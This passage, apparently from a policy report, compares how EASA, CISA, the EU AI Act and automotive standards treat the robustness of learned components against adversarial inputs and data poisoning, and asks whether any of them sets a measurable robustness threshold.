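In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07), covering systems that assist people or work with them under human oversight. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal excludes reinforcement learning, knowledge-based, hybrid and generative AI.

The proposal also bars certified systems from learning in operation, as EASA explains in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. Developers must train models offline and document every update. An attacker therefore can't corrupt a model by feeding it false data in flight, though the original training data could still contain poisoned examples. EASA also plans initial limits on how critical a function AI may perform.

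EASA plans a second proposal to link these specifications to existing aviation rules. In June, EASA (2026) also released Proposed Issue 03 of its separate concept paper on AI for comment. This non-binding document builds on guidance from 2024 and adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which reasons from explicit knowledge), and advanced automation in which the human may be remote or absent. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on its opening chapters, the document allows some use of large language models under strict limits but treats artificial general intelligence as impossible to certify at present.

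EASA (2026) advises aviation authorities to ask whether a developer's evidence of robustness covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) summarizes EASA's earlier guidance, which calls for evidence that a model is stable and robust throughout its operational design domain, the full range of conditions it is meant to handle. The paper points out that no finite set of tests can establish this for a large range of inputs.

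*From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) describes one approach EASA suggests, which is to divide the range of conditions into small boxes and check the data and the model's stability in each. With ten intervals per condition, three conditions give 1,000 boxes, but ten conditions give 10 billion. Even complete coverage could miss an attack, because the box for "clear weather, runway ahead, 500 metres up" may contain thousands of images but none of a runway painted to mislead the model.

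The concept paper separates explainability for pilots and other users, who need the right information at the right moment, from explainability for engineers, certifiers and accident investigators, who need technical detail. In the water-plant studies, attribution methods worked better on archived data than at the first alarm, so investigators' needs may be easier to meet than users'.

The paper also proposes lowering the required level of assurance by one step for systems that make flying safer overall, though never for the most catastrophic failures. If the evidence for that benefit comes from ordinary flights, it will be of little use in judging safety under attack.

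The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that humans must remain the only decision-makers and that "black box" systems are unsuitable for safety-critical work. A strict reading would exclude most neural networks used for vision. The flight-training company CAE described the framework more favourably, as a way to ensure that AI meets "appropriate safety expectations by design". CAE is not neutral, since Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* lists it as a member of EASA's rulemaking group, along with Amazon, Thales and Boeing.

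### Infrastructure

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners in the United States and allied countries is voluntary. It gives plant operators four principles:

1. Understand AI, including its particular risks.
2. Consider whether AI suits the task better than established technology.
3. Set up governance, testing and clear responsibilities.
4. Build in human oversight and fail-safes.

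The agencies advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, because problems can grow before anyone notices. Where AI changes the control logic, a safety threshold or a conflicting reading from another sensor should prompt a person to step in. Staff should also learn to check AI outputs against other sensors and their own senses. Such a check would expose a forged tank level unless the attacker had also altered the second source.

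People are an imperfect safeguard. The agencies warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills they need to run the plant by hand. EASA writes that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough and asks for training, alerts and a workable way to override the system.

As fail-safes, operators should set thresholds at which the plant switches back to non-AI control, and plan how to bypass or replace a failed model. They should also send data out of the plant's network to the AI system without giving it permanent access to the plant. This limits the damage if someone breaks into the AI system, but it does not stop false data from producing bad advice.

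The agencies note that current international AI standards mostly cover office IT. They also consider it an open question whether tools for explaining AI decisions are good enough for industrial plants.

### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, their providers must take measures against poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components and adversarial examples. UN Regulation 155 leaves out these threats. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* describes a draft European standard for preventing, detecting and responding to them.

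These requirements apply only indirectly to cars and aircraft. The Act amends the laws for each sector so that the European Commission must take the requirements into account when it writes new vehicle or aviation rules. Article 108 makes this change for aviation and is the legal basis for EASA's proposal. Future vehicle rules will therefore determine how strongly Article 15 affects driverless cars.

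The Act applies more directly to infrastructure, where it classifies AI used as a safety component in supplying water, gas or electricity as high-risk. Its introductory text excludes components used only for cybersecurity. A learned controller that keeps grid voltages safe could be covered, while a detector that only looks for intruders probably would not be.

These duties have not yet taken effect. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as infrastructure, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to The National Law Review's July 2026 article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The second date does not apply to cars and aircraft, which depend on their own sectors' rules.

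### Whether any document sets a robustness threshold

None of these documents sets a measurable level of robustness that a learned component must reach under attack.

| Document | Deliberate deception of a model | Who proposes the acceptable level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ISO 21448 | Excludes cybersecurity threats | Developer |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Covered if the threat analysis includes it | Manufacturer |
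| UN Regulation 155 | Not listed, but other relevant threats count | Manufacturer |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Robustness is one of the safety properties | Developer |
| UN Regulation 185 | Depends on the safety case | Manufacturer |
| EASA's proposals | Robustness testing and monitoring of cyber threats | Applicant |
| CISA's guidance | Names adversarial inputs and data poisoning | Plant operator |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Names adversarial examples and data poisoning | Provider |

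CISA's guidance shows how much easier it is to set targets for ordinary performance than for resisting manipulation. Its fictional example of AI that predicts generator failures has goals of 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs. The example requires only that false alarms be "rare", and it has no target for resisting manipulation.

*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) criticizes AI rules in general for lacking verifiable risk thresholds and cites DO-178, the standard for aircraft software, as proof that such thresholds are possible. The comparison is only partly convincing, because DO-178 mainly specifies how thoroughly engineers must develop and test software, not how often it may fail. But it does include measurable requirements that an inspector can check, such as how much of the code the tests must exercise.

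A badly chosen robustness threshold could be worse than none. If a regulator required 70% accuracy when an attacker changes each pixel value by up to 8/255, the leading model on CIFAR-10 would pass, but the test would not measure its resistance to printed patches.

A threshold for the whole vehicle would be more useful. A regulator could require that a car fail to stop for fewer than 1% of altered stop signs. Testers would need 299 independent runs without a failure to show this with 95% confidence, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%. The result would apply only to the kinds of attack tested, so the regulator would also have to specify how much time, equipment and model access testers get to design new attacks against the finished car.
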